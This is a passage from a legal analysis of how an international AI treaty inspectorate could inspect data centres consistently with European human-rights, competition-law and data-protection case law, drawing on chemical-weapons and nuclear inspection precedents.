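| Bosphorus presumption | Possible, if Germany has no discretion and the Inspectorate offers comparable protection | Unlikely, because Germany keeps discretion over access | Unlikely, because Germany keeps discretion over the whole inspection |
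| Where a company can challenge entry | The Inspectorate's tribunal, if there is one | German courts | German courts |
| Where a company can challenge a breach report | The Inspectorate's tribunal, if there is one | The Inspectorate's tribunal, if there is one | German courts, if a German authority makes the finding |

A drafter could easily overlook the last row. Under escorted inspection, the Frankfurt operator can challenge the entry in court, but its real complaint is that the inspectors miscounted. German judges could examine the count if Germany stopped the chip deliveries, but if the United States stopped them, the operator would have no German decision to challenge.

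Direct inspection is rare even within Europe. The nearest example is the Euratom Treaty of 1957, which gives the European Commission's nuclear inspectors access at all times to places, data and people. If an operator resists, the Commission can ask the President of the Court of Justice for an order, which the President must decide on within three days. Even then, national authorities have to secure the inspectors' entry, because the Commission has no police. An AI inspectorate would have none either, so it would gain little in practice from a power of direct inspection, which would require it to satisfy the Solange condition in full.

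National inspection is the easiest design to defend in court, but it is also the one that rival states are least likely to accept. A government that suspects China of running a secret training cluster will not take a Chinese official's word that the building is empty, and China would not trust an American official's word either.

### Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is the most developed example of escorted inspection. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. They routinely inspect chemical plants, and any member state can request a challenge inspection of a site in another member state.

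Part X of the convention's Verification Annex (online as the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*) sets the timetable for challenge inspections. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands. It then has 24 hours to accept the boundary the accusing state drew around the site or propose another, and must bring the team to the site within 36 hours of landing. The two sides may argue about the boundary for another 72 hours. Access must begin no later than 108 hours after landing, which can be five days after the state first heard of the inspection. For most declared facilities, the team must arrive within 24 hours, and only a briefing of up to three hours may delay it further.

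Five days is tolerable for chemicals, because they leave traces. Within 12 hours of the team's landing, the inspected state also has to start recording the vehicles that leave the site. Recording vehicles would be useful at a data centre too, since someone might drive the chips away. But an operator can delete a log in seconds and send a trained model abroad over a network. An AI treaty would need a duty to preserve records from the moment of notice, and a national official would have to impose it on the company.

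Managed access allows the inspected state to cover equipment, remove papers, log off computers, or let inspectors choose a few buildings at random instead of seeing them all. In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it hides has nothing to do with the suspected breach. The list of permitted measures would need rewriting for AI, because computers are incidental to the inspection of a chemical plant but are the main thing inspectors would examine in a data centre.

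Paragraph 41 is the most useful provision for a European court. It requires the state to allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account "any constitutional obligations" concerning property, searches and seizures. The state may also protect national security through managed access, but it may not use either ground to conceal a breach. Under paragraph 42, a state that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way.

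Paragraph 41 largely prevents the conflict of duties that Ireland faced over the aircraft in Dublin, because a German judge can refuse a search on constitutional grounds without automatically putting Germany in breach of the treaty. But with that discretion, Germany could probably not rely on the Bosphorus presumption.

These rules have had little testing. The United States accused Iran of violating the convention for years without requesting a challenge inspection.

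### How Germany put the convention into law

Germany treated the convention as an ordinary treaty. In the bill to approve it, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Übereinkommen vom 13. Januar 1993* (1994), the government relied on Article 59(2) of the Basic Law, which covers treaties that govern Germany's political relations or concern matters of federal legislation. The bill also let the government adopt later administrative and technical changes to the convention by regulation. An AI treaty would need this power more often, but parliament would have to vote again on any change that gave inspectors new powers over companies.

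The rules for companies were in a second bill, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Ausführungsgesetzes zu dem Übereinkommen vom 13. Januar 1993* (1994), because the inspections would interfere substantially with private rights. The government explained that the convention had given inspectors no sovereign powers, so they could not give a company orders. Under the bill, inspectors make requests to the leader of a German escort group, who turns the requests into orders. The company may lodge an objection and then sue, but it must comply in the meantime, since a lawsuit could otherwise outlast the inspection. Refusal can bring a fine, or up to five years in prison if it could seriously endanger Germany's foreign relations.

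The bill had different rules for entry and search. Inspectors could enter business premises in working hours, question staff and read records without involving a judge. A search, meaning a deliberate effort to find evidence of a breach, required a regional court order and facts suggesting that it would find some. If there was no time to ask the court, the escort leader could authorize the search. The leader could also limit how far an observer from the accusing state followed the team, which AI companies would value if a competitor was based in that state.

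Under the bill, Germany was also liable for any damage an inspector caused, as if a German official had caused it, and the injured company could sue in the ordinary courts. This provision is worth copying because it closes part of the gap that immunity leaves, but it could be expensive. If an inspector leaked a leading AI model, the developer might claim billions from the German government.

A later bill before the Deutscher Bundestag proposed the same escort rule for the treaty banning nuclear tests. The *Gesetz zur Änderung des Ausführungsgesetzes zum Chemiewaffenübereinkommen sowie außenwirtschaftlicher Vorschriften* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2024) restated that no chemical weapons inspection may take place without an escort. The export control office provides the escort for civilian sites, and the armed forces' verification centre provides it for military ones. In a challenge inspection, the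 Foreign Office decides which kind of site is the main target. A data centre that serves both banks and the army would need such a decision.

The Constitutional Court does not have to accept the government's view that an escorted inspection involves no transfer of sovereign powers. In 1984 it held that Germany had transferred such powers to NATO by letting the United States station missiles there that only the American president could launch. If an AI treaty obliged the escort to pass on every request unchanged, a judge might well conclude that the Inspectorate was giving the orders, so the escort leader needs real authority to refuse or narrow a request.

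This arrangement is even harder to apply to auditors who work inside AI firms for months, because no ministry will send an official to sit beside each of them every day. A German authority could instead order the firm to admit a named auditor for a fixed period and purpose. The firm could challenge the order whenever the authority issued or renewed it.

### The American warrant procedure

American law gives judges a larger role. Under the US Code's *Inspections* subchapter, which Congress enacted in 1998, a national authority must authorise every chemical weapons inspection, and an FBI agent accompanies the team at almost every site. The government must first ask the owner for consent. The owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason", in which case the government needs a warrant.

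For a routine inspection, the government needs an administrative warrant. The judge must issue one promptly if the government swears, among other things, that the plant is subject to inspection and that the inspectors chose it by the convention's procedures. For a challenge inspection where the owner has refused consent, the government needs a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that someone has broken the law. The government must also show the judge the accusing state's evidence.

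This difference matters for the automatic triggers in the Uppsala proposal. American law already allows software to pick plants at random for some routine inspections, partly to spread inspections fairly between regions. Unlike random selection, an anomaly alert implies that the owner is under suspicion, so a judge would want to know how often the software is wrong. A treaty could reduce the difficulty by providing for frequent random visits, which need no suspicion, to declared data centres and reserving challenge inspections for undeclared sites.

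Two other American provisions would be harmful in an AI treaty. The first excludes research data, among other categories, from inspections unless the convention requires it to be covered. At an AI company, research data would include most of the records of a training run. The second lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to give access within 108 hours.

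### Nuclear inspections

IAEA inspectors can get in faster. Many states have added an Additional Protocol to their basic agreement with the agency. The protocol gives inspectors access to more places so they can look for undeclared nuclear material. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021), inspectors usually give at least 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough for a place on a site they are already inspecting. The notice can be shorter still in exceptional circumstances, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. The two-hour rule would suit a large data centre, where inspectors counting chips in one hall might want to see the next before anyone could empty it.

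National law still governs entry. In the United States, a warrant can limit what inspectors see (US Code, *Procedures for complementary access*). German law excludes measures that endanger trade secrets (VerifZusAusfG, *Zweck und Begrenzung der Sicherungsmaßnahmen*). Such a broad exclusion might work in a nuclear plant, where inspectors mainly track material, but it would give an AI developer grounds to object to almost any measure beyond counting chips.

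### If the EU joins the treaty

The EU could join an AI treaty alongside its member states, and there is a nuclear precedent for this. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Ausführungsgesetzes zu dem Übereinkommen vom 5. April 1973* records that the European Atomic Energy Community, West Germany and six other states were all parties to the April 1973 agreement with the IAEA.

If the EU then adopted a regulation to carry out the AI treaty, the EU Charter would bind the European Commission and the German officials who escorted inspectors under that regulation. A company could challenge a Commission decision in the EU's General Court and a German order in a German court, which could refer questions to the Court of Justice. After *Kadi*, neither the Commission nor Germany could avoid that review by citing the treaty.

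EU membership might also let Germany rely on the Bosphorus presumption even if the Inspectorate had no tribunal, because the Strasbourg court already accepts that the EU's protection is comparable. The regulation would have to leave German officials no discretion, just as the Irish officials who impounded the aircraft had none. The argument would work for an entry order that EU judges could review fully, but it would be much weaker for a breach report if those judges never saw the evidence.

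The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand access to general-purpose AI models, including their source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate them. The Commission could perhaps appoint the Inspectorate's staff as those experts and escort them.

### How far European courts reach

Most leading AI developers are American or Chinese and do much of their work outside Europe. If inspectors visit a data centre in Texas with an American escort, no European court can review the visit. The Convention protects people of any nationality, but normally only on the territory of its member states. In *Banković* (2001), the Strasbourg court declined to hear a case about NATO's bombing of a television station in Belgrade because the victims were not within the jurisdiction of the European states involved. A Texan company that complained about Germany's vote for an inspection would have even less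 chance of being heard.

The owner's nationality matters much less at a site in Europe. Bosphorus Airways and Kadi were both foreign, and European courts heard their claims. An American developer with a data centre in Frankfurt could challenge a German entry order through its German subsidiary. If the logs the inspectors wanted were in California, the court could do little to help them. The escort could order the subsidiary to produce what it controlled, but the Inspectorate would have to ask the American authorities for the rest.

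European courts could also become involved when a European government acts on a report about a site outside Europe. Suppose inspectors find a breach at a data centre in China, and the Netherlands responds by stopping exports of Dutch chip-making machines to the company that runs it. The company could challenge that decision in a Dutch court. The EU's rules on personal data also apply to European users' records held abroad, so they can affect an inspection even if no European official takes part.

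### Would other states accept such a charter?

Governments outside Europe might reasonably ask why European case law should shape a treaty that mainly concerns American and Chinese companies. The United States and China could also make a treaty between themselves, and European judges would then have a say only over sites in Europe and European exports.

The objection is weak on entry. Paragraph 41 leaves each state to apply its own constitution and mentions no European court, and more than 190 states have accepted it, including the United States and China. American law is in some ways stricter than German law, since an owner who refuses consent can insist on a warrant even for a routine visit. A charter with national escorts and a similar clause would meet most European demands about entry and give American companies what they already have under the chemical weapons law.

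The objection is much stronger against a tribunal that could overturn breach reports. China and the United States might refuse to let companies sue an international security body. The treaty could make the tribunal optional, but then a German company could have a false report set aside while a Chinese competitor could not. Governments would soon complain of unequal treatment.

Exceptions for governments threaten inspections more than European rights do. If China copied the American national security exception, its president could close any Chinese data centre to inspectors. The charter should therefore recognise constitutional limits on searches without letting a head of state cancel an inspection. If a judge refuses a warrant, the state should have a fixed number of days to answer the suspicion in another way, for example with purchase records or a chip count by inspectors acceptable to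 both sides.

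## Due process for firms and staff during an inspection

A company that challenges an order to open its data centre will find little case law on arms inspectors but plenty on cartel raids and tax audits, which European companies challenge far more often. Those rulings bind the German escort directly, because the escort's orders are acts of a European state. They would not bind an inspectorate that gave its own orders, but a court deciding whether the inspectorate's protection of rights was equivalent would use them for comparison.

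### The decision to inspect

On 19 November 1985 French officials raided 56 companies at once, looking for evidence that road builders were rigging public tenders. They took several thousand documents under a 1945 ordinance that required no warrant, and some of the documents concerned contracts outside the investigation. Three of the companies complained to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgment in *Case of Société Colas Est and Others v. France* (2002) was the first to treat company offices as a home. The judges accepted that an operation on this scale could be justified to stop evidence from disappearing, but they objected that the officials alone had decided the number, length and scope of the inspections, with no warrant and no senior police officer present.

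Each company received €5,000. They had also asked for the return of their fines, 14 million francs in all, but the court would not speculate about what a lawful inspection would have found.

Competition officials raided a Czech bakery, Delta Pekárny, in November 2003 on suspicion of a cartel. According to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *No more dawn raids in the Czech Republic* (2014), the bakery had to pay the maximum procedural fine of 300,000 koruna, about €11,000, for refusing to let the officials examine its data in depth. In October 2014 the Strasbourg court found a violation because no judge had authorised the raid and no court had effectively reviewed it, though effective review afterwards would have made up for the missing warrant.

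The Czech authority stopped its raids that autumn. It resumed them in March 2015 without any change in the law (Wolters Kluwer, *The Prohibition on Dawn Raids in the Czech Republic has Ended*, 2015). More than fourteen years after the 2003 raid, the country's Supreme Administrative Court confirmed that the raid had been lawful and upheld a cartel fine of 52.8 million koruna on three bakery companies (Mondaq, 2018).

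The fullest guidance on what a decision to inspect must contain comes from thirteen complaints by businesses in and around Foggia, in southern Italy. Tax officials and the Revenue Police had inspected the businesses between 2018 and 2022. Some authorisations gave no reason except that the Revenue Police wanted evidence. The officers could ask for any document they thought relevant, and at one company they copied the data on the server. Italy's highest court had ruled that inspections of business premises did not require stated reasons.

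In *Italgomme Pneumatici S.r.l. and Others v. Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that efficiency might justify inspecting without a warrant in tax matters. It still found a violation because nothing limited the officials' discretion and no court could effectively review how they used it. A business could go to the tax courts only if the inspection led to a tax demand, perhaps years later. An official called the Taxpayer's Guarantor also heard complaints but could only make recommendations, which the Court did not consider an effective remedy.

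The judges then told Italy what to change. Its rules must set out when officials may inspect, and officials must justify each inspection under those rules. By the time the audit starts, the business must know the reasons, the scope, its right to professional help and what will happen if it refuses. The business must be able to go to court whether or not a tax demand follows. If it thinks the officials are breaking the law, it must be able to get a quick, binding ruling before they finish.

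An AI treaty that let companies appeal only against breach reports would repeat the Italian mistake. If inspectors spent three weeks in the data centre near Frankfurt, copied half its records and found nothing wrong, the operator would have no report to appeal against.

Routine visits without any suspicion should still be possible. The Italian government said it chose businesses by their size, their risk and the time since their last audit. The judges were prepared to accept such criteria if they bound the officials. But they worried that officials could apply the criteria selectively if nobody outside knew which premises had been inspected. The Inspectorate could publish its criteria and, some months later, a list of the sites it had visited.

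An inspection needs stated reasons even when someone outside the inspecting agency has approved it. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Edilsud 2014 S.r.l. Semplificata and Ferreri v. Italy* (2026), a public prosecutor had authorised the inspection of a small company registered at its owner's home. Officers searched the whole house, including bedrooms and bathrooms, and two cars. Italian law did not require the prosecutor to give reasons, so the court found another violation. Italy had amended its law in 2025, but Rovagnati (2025) argues in *Osservazioni in tema di adeguamento alla sentenza "Italgomme" della Corte EDU* that the amendment does not satisfy the earlier *Italgomme* judgment.

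The Court of Justice in Luxembourg takes much the same view of the European Commission, which can inspect companies under competition law without a warrant unless they resist. In 2015 the Court decided how much inspectors may know when they arrive. On 29 March 2011 Commission inspectors had come to Deutsche Bahn, the German railway, to investigate whether its energy subsidiary favoured other companies in the group. The Commission had also told them beforehand about a separate complaint against another subsidiary, DUSS. They found papers about DUSS, and the next day, while the first inspection was still under way, the Commission adopted a second decision to cover those papers, according to Noerr's *Dawn Raids*.

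Inspectors who happen to find evidence of another breach may follow it up. In *Deutsche Bahn*, the court held that the discovery was not accidental and annulled the second and third decisions. *On dawn raids and the ECJ's Judgment in Deutsche Bahn* (Chillin'Competition, 2015) points out that the Commission could have avoided the problem by naming both suspicions in one decision.

AI inspectors would often arrive knowing more about a developer than the inspection requires. Several governments might have sent intelligence about the same developer, and an auditor who has worked inside the firm for months will have heard about many other matters. The Inspectorate should keep a record of what it told each team, and the decision ordering the inspection should list every suspicion it wants to pursue.

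An authority can lose its whole case if its inspection decision is vague. In April 2015 a Spanish court annulled €61 million in fines on five electricity companies and their industry association. The order to inspect the association had not properly defined the investigation's scope, and the whole case rested on evidence from that inspection, according to Jones Day's *Dawn raids by French competition watchdog trampled on fundamental rights* (2015).

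The suspicion also needs evidence. In July 2025 the EU's General Court annulled part of a decision to inspect the tyre maker Michelin, because the Commission lacked serious enough indications that price-fixing took place before 16 January 2019. The Commission cannot use what it seized about that earlier period (European Rubber Journal, *Michelin wins partial EU court victory in anti-trust case*, 2025). An alert from monitoring software would presumably have to meet the same standard.

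### Searching and copying

A warrant alone does not determine what inspectors may take. In October 2007 French officials searched two construction companies, Vinci and GTM, for evidence of collusion over hospital contracts. A Paris judge had given fifteen pages of reasons for authorising the search and had limited it to the hospital business. But the officials took some employees' entire mailboxes, including correspondence with lawyers.

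In *Affaire Vinci Construction et GTM Génie Civil et Services c. France* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights did not consider the seizure indiscriminate. The officials had tried to limit the search to the subject of their investigation, and they had left the companies a copy of everything and an inventory with file names, locations and digital fingerprints. But the court found a violation because the companies could not see or discuss the documents during the search, and the French judge who heard their complaint checked only the formalities. If a company identifies particular documents as privileged or irrelevant and explains why, a judge must examine them and order their return or deletion if the company is right. The court found a separate violation because the companies could not appeal on the facts against the authorisation of the search.

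Two years later it accepted a French seizure at the drug company Janssen-Cilag, because the safeguards had worked in practice. Mondaq's *Janssen Cilag SAS v France* advises companies to mark privileged documents in the ordinary course of business so that they can point them out later.

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between clients and their lawyers, but its scope varies. Under EU competition law, it covers only communications with independent lawyers qualified in Europe, and only those connected with the client's defence. The Court of Justice confirmed in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that it does not cover communications with in-house lawyers. An American developer that relied on its general counsel and a law firm in San Francisco would have no privilege under this rule. A treaty could extend privilege to lawyers admitted in any member state. It should then specify that test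 results and compute logs do not become privileged when someone sends them to a lawyer. Otherwise, developers will copy their lawyers in on every safety test to make the results privileged.

According to Jones Day, France's highest court ruled in 2013 that investigators breach privilege as soon as they take a protected document, even if they mean to return it. The European Commission's procedure reduces this risk. Since 2013 its inspectors have copied and indexed a company's data, searched it on the spot by keyword, and taken away only the relevant files on an encrypted drive. They leave the company a copy and wipe their own equipment. If they run out of time, they put the remaining data in a sealed envelope and invite the company to be present when they open it.

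A sealed envelope is good enough for emails, but a copy of a leading AI model in the Inspectorate's safe would be a target for intelligence services. Some of the Italian tax officials sealed the records, left them on the company's premises and told a company representative that tampering with them would be a crime. This approach would suit a data centre better than taking a copy away.

Phones get stronger protection because they reveal so much about their owners' private lives. The leading case, *Landeck* (2024), began when Austrian customs officers found 85 grams of cannabis in a parcel and the police tried to unlock the addressee's phone. According to VBB's *AG Opinion in Imagens Medicas* (2025), the Court of Justice held that investigators in a criminal case need approval from a court or an independent body before they access a phone's contents, unless the circumstances are exceptional.

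Companies argued that office email deserved similar protection. Portugal's competition authority had seized emails in three investigations with a public prosecutor's authorisation but no judge's. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument in July 2026 (*Inspections by a competition authority*, 2026). It held that business emails are protected communications, but that an authority may seize them without a judge's prior approval if the law strictly limits the power and courts can fully review its use afterwards. The court counted the prosecutor's independence in Portugal's favour. A court or an independent administrative body must still approve access in advance to phones and computers that employees also use privately.

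This exception could cover much of what AI inspectors want to read, since engineers may well discuss training runs on their own phones. The escort should therefore have a judge on call. A panel inside the Inspectorate might qualify as an independent body, but probably not if its members answered to the official who ordered the inspection.

### Who has to answer questions

The Court of Justice settled the rule for companies in *Orkem* (1989), after the Commission sent a French chemical company questions about a suspected plastics cartel. A company must supply facts and documents even if they help prove its guilt. It need not give answers that amount to admitting a breach, because the Commission must prove the breach itself. The court struck out questions about the purpose of the producers' pricing measures.

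Inspectors could therefore require the operator near Frankfurt to list every chip that left the building in May and produce the delivery notes, but not to explain why it had concealed the chips. The distinction is harder to apply when the treaty sets a numerical limit, such as a cap on the computing power used in a training run, because an honest answer about the total may amount to admitting a breach. Drafters can avoid much of this difficulty by requiring companies to record such figures routinely, because European courts protect existing records much less than forced answers.

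Individuals have a stronger right to silence than firms. In *DB v Consob* (2021), the Italian market regulator had fined a man €300,000 for insider dealing and a further €50,000 for postponing a hearing several times and then declining to answer questions. The Court of Justice held that people who face criminal penalties, or administrative penalties of a criminal nature, may refuse to answer even factual questions if the answers could be used to establish their guilt. They may not refuse to attend a hearing or keep postponing it.

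An engineer questioned during an inspection may not know whether they are a witness or a suspect. They may answer questions on the company's behalf, and a prosecutor may later read the transcript. In a similar case, British government inspectors compelled Ernest Saunders, the chief executive of Guinness, to answer questions about a takeover, and prosecutors then used his answers at his trial. In 1996 the Strasbourg court held that this use had made the trial unfair, although it did not object to the questioning itself.

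A charter could copy that division by requiring staff to answer questions about the company's work and barring every member state from using the answers against them. Staff would also need access to their own lawyer, because the company's lawyer may defend the company by blaming them.

Employees who talk voluntarily face a different danger, which is that the inspectorate may reveal who they are. In 1973 Stanley Adams, a manager at the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, told the Commission about its practices in the vitamin market. The Commission later handed over copies of documents from which Roche could identify him, and Swiss police arrested him. In 1985 the Court of Justice found Adams partly responsible and ordered the Commission to pay half of his losses, an order it could not have made against an inspectorate with full immunity.

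### Model weights and other secrets

A model's weights are the numbers that a training run produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without having paid to develop it. EU law protects information as a trade secret if the information is secret, its secrecy gives it commercial value, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Unpublished weights, training methods and source code normally meet that definition. The EU Charter protects intellectual property, and in 2006 the German Constitutional Court treated the protection of business secrets as part of occupational freedom. It ruled for Deutsche Telekom, which opposed the disclosure of its cost documents to competitors.

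None of this gives a developer an absolute right to refuse, because authorities may demand secrets when they have a good enough reason and protect what they receive. Disputes will usually be about whether inspectors need the information they demand. They do not need the weights to count chips, and they can often test a model for dangerous capabilities on the developer's machines. Managed access could therefore start from a rule that weights stay on site unless no test there can answer the inspectors' question.

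The risk is greater when the Inspectorate passes information on. After *Kadi II*, European authorities that act on a breach report need the evidence behind it, but some governments receiving that evidence may have AI companies of their own to support. The Court of Justice faced a smaller version of this problem in *AKZO Chemie* (1986), when the Commission had given a company's documents to the competitor that had complained about it. The court held that before handing over documents, the Commission must decide whether they contain business secrets, tell the company, and give it time to go to court. A charter could allow a few working days for a court challenge and let the Inspectorate send authorities a version without the secrets in the meantime.

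The Chemical Weapons Convention requires inspectors to sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. Five years may be long enough for weights, which newer models soon make obsolete, but a training method could remain valuable for longer. The Inspectorate would also need to stop its staff from moving straight to competitors of the companies they had inspected.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is much weaker on compensation, because it says that the organisation is not liable if its staff leak secrets. The EU must compensate for damage its institutions and officials cause in their work, so an AI inspectorate with the same exemption would protect firms less well than EU law does. National liability, like Germany's under its chemical weapons bill, covers inspections in one country and may not cover a leak from headquarters. Member states could finance a capped compensation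 fund, but a court would ask why a developer should bear losses above the cap. Without a cap, some governments would probably refuse to join.

### The breach report

An inspected company should see the evidence and be able to reply before the Inspectorate reports a breach. In the Frankfurt case, this might end the matter within a week. The operator would read that some chips were missing and send the manufacturer's repair receipts, and the inspectors would correct their count.

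Article 41 of the EU Charter requires the EU's own institutions to hear people before taking a measure against them, show them their file and give reasons. Courts enforce these duties strictly. In 2011 the Court of Justice annulled fines on the chemical company Solvay partly because the Commission had lost several folders of the file. Nobody could say what the folders contained, so the court could not rule out that Solvay would have found something useful in them. Inspectors who overwrite their camera recordings after a month could lose a case for the same reason.

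A published report can do harm even if no penalty follows. The European Commission's published decision on a chemicals cartel named Pergan as a participant, although the Commission could no longer fine the company. Pergan could not challenge the finding because the decision was not addressed to it. In 2007 the EU's Court of First Instance ruled that the Commission was wrong to refuse to remove the references. On this reasoning, the Inspectorate should not name a supplier or customer in a report about another firm unless that supplier or customer can contest what the report says.

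The Inspectorate's defenders could answer with *Fayed v. United Kingdom* (1994). British government inspectors had published a report concluding that the Fayed brothers lied about their wealth and background when they bought the company that owned Harrods. The Strasbourg court held that the brothers had no right to a full court hearing on the report, because the inspectors had only investigated and had not decided anyone's legal rights. Governments need to be able to investigate and publish what they find.

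That argument works for a report that states only discuss. It fails if the treaty says that states "shall" stop chip deliveries once the Inspectorate reports a breach, because the report then determines the outcome for the company. A drafter who chooses "shall" should give the company the main protections of a trial before the report is made, or suspend the report's effects until a tribunal has ruled. Even in the British case, the law required the inspectors to give people a fair chance to answer serious criticism.

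### What the AI Act offers

The EU's AI Act already covers some of this for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind the leading chatbots. Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for documents and information, but it must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants, and set a deadline. If the answers are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It must give reasons for seeking access. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model.

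Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks. An authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and explain how to appeal. It must normally give the provider at least ten working days to comment before it acts. In an urgent case it can act at once, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

The Commission's powers to enforce these duties were due to start in August 2026 for newer models and in August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. The detailed rules took effect on 10 August 2026. They cover subjects including the technical means of access, the choice of experts, access to the file, confidentiality, and written observations on preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's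 *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS reported that the draft rules allowed the Commission to demand access to model weights, hosting infrastructure and source code.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for a refusal, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

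An AI treaty could borrow heavily from these rules for its provisions on replying to findings and choosing outside experts. Developers selling in Europe already have to follow them. The rules are less useful for challenge inspections, because Articles 91 to 94 do not let the Commission enter a building unannounced and so have no provisions on searching offices or sealing copies. They also do not mention self-incrimination, so a provider would have to rely on *Orkem* and the Charter for protection against it.

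### Can inspections still come as a surprise?

Inspectors may object, with reason, that these rights give a company time to hide what it is doing. A lawyer who argues over the wording of a decision can delay a team for an hour, and deleting a log takes far less. But no European court has required an authority to warn a company before a raid. In *Colas Est* the judges accepted the reason for raiding every site at once. A judge can also issue a warrant without telling the company.

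Rights can wait if a later ruling can still repair the harm. A court can exclude evidence from an unlawful search of an office, but it cannot make an inspector forget a lawyer's letter or retrieve weights that someone has leaked. The case law broadly follows this logic:

| Safeguard | Latest time for it |
|---|---|
| Written reasons and scope | When the inspectors arrive |
| A judge's view on entering business premises | In a full review afterwards, unless national law requires a warrant |
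| Independent approval to open a device with private data | Before they open it, except in an emergency |
| Protection of privileged documents | Before they read them, under EU law |
| Right not to incriminate oneself | When they ask the question |
| A binding ruling on whether they are exceeding their powers | Before the inspection ends |
| Access to the evidence and a chance to reply | Before the final report |

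Most of the rights that apply on arrival delay an inspection only slightly. The inspectors can hand over a two-page decision at the gate while the escort orders the company to preserve its records. The European Commission's inspectors do not have to wait for a company's lawyer, but they may allow a short wait and secure the computers in the meantime. If the company disputes a document, they can seal it and carry on with the rest. Access to private phones could cause longer delays, so the escort should be able to hold a phone, switched off, until a judge decides.

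In an emergency, such as when inspectors find a model that is about to help someone attack a power grid, they cannot wait ten working days for the developer's comments. The charter could let the Inspectorate send governments a provisional warning at once, provided that it hears the developer within days and the warning lapses if nobody confirms it. States could suspend access to the model or withhold chips in response. They should not order the developer to delete the weights before its hearing, because no tribunal could reverse the deletion.

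## Personal data: showing protection equivalent to EU law

The rules on searches and hearings protect an inspected company and the staff whom inspectors question, but the company's records also contain data about other people, most of whom will never learn of the inspection. The EU protects them mainly through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018 and limits what personal data companies and authorities in the EU may send to an international organisation. The Inspectorate's immunity would not remove these limits, because they bind the sender. A data centre operator that hands over logs unlawfully risks a fine from its national data protection authority, so its lawyers may well tell it to refuse.

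### The people in the records

Personal data is any information about an identifiable living person. Chip counts and electricity readings seldom contain any, but much of the other material an inspectorate would collect does. Entry records show which technician was in the server hall at night. Messages between engineers show their opinions of a safety test and sometimes of their manager. Any cameras that inspectors installed to watch the chips would also film the people who maintain them.

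User conversations would probably be the largest category of personal data. If a data centre runs a chatbot, its logs may contain millions of conversations in which people describe an illness, a political opinion or a failing marriage. Information about health, politics, religion or sex life belongs to the GDPR's special categories, which nobody may process unless a listed exception applies.

Training data also includes information about people who have never used the product, because developers collect text from websites that mention them. An inspectorate that copies the model instead of the data may still hold personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, advised in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data does not automatically count as anonymous.

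Whistleblowers and the colleagues they accuse would appear in few records, but if those records leaked, they could lose their jobs or be jailed, as Stanley Adams was after a leak. Replacing names with codes makes a leak less harmful, but the GDPR generally still applies if whoever holds the file has a realistic way to identify the people in it.

### Three routes for a transfer

The EU's rules on transferring personal data abroad also cover transfers to international organisations, even those based in the EU. A company in Berlin must follow them when it sends personal data to the European Patent Organisation in Munich, and the same would apply to data sent to the Inspectorate if it were based in Vienna or The Hague.

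The sender first needs a legal basis for disclosing the data at all, such as a duty under German law to answer inspectors. It then needs a ground for the transfer. The EDPB's *Opinion 07/2025 regarding the European Commission Draft Implementing Decision* (2025) outlines three, each available only if the one before it is not:

1. An adequacy decision under Article 45. The European Commission finds that the organisation protects personal data to a level essentially equivalent to EU law. Anyone in the EU can then send it data without further authorisation.
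2. Appropriate safeguards under Article 46. The sender provides safeguards itself, usually through a contract or an agreement between public bodies. The people concerned must have enforceable rights and effective legal remedies.
3. An exception under Article 49. The sender relies on one of a few listed situations, such as important reasons of public interest.

In July 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that safeguards in a contract must also give people protection essentially equivalent to that under EU law, so Article 46 of the GDPR does not offer a lower standard. The judgment, *Facebook Ireland and Schrems*, is usually called Schrems II.

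The Commission's standard contractual clauses would be a poor fit for an inspectorate. The version in that case let the sender's data protection authority audit the recipient, and it put the contract under the law of the sender's country. An international organisation could hardly accept either term without giving up part of its immunity.

The GDPR also accepts a binding and enforceable agreement between public bodies, which would work better. The operator near Frankfurt would give its records to the German escort, and the escort would pass them to the Inspectorate under that agreement.

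The exceptions in Article 49 of the GDPR might cover a single challenge inspection after an accident, but they are a poor basis for monthly deliveries of logs because regulators read them narrowly. Consent is also a poor basis, since an engineer who expects trouble for refusing has not agreed freely.

Calling inspections a matter of national security may not exempt them from EU data protection law. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and the GDPR does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, but the CJEU reads these exclusions strictly. It held that they concern the activities of states and their authorities, and that a transfer between two companies stays under the GDPR even if a foreign security service may later use the data. In October 2020 it also applied EU privacy law to British rules that made telecoms companies pass data to intelligence agencies.

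The GDPR's exclusions are fairly narrow. If Germany's foreign intelligence service sent the Inspectorate a tip about a hidden data centre, the GDPR would probably not apply, though the Basic Law and the European Convention on Human Rights still would. If the Frankfurt operator handed over its logs, the GDPR would apply, however important the treaty was for security. Police and prosecutors follow a separate EU directive with its own transfer rules.

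### "Essentially equivalent" in data law

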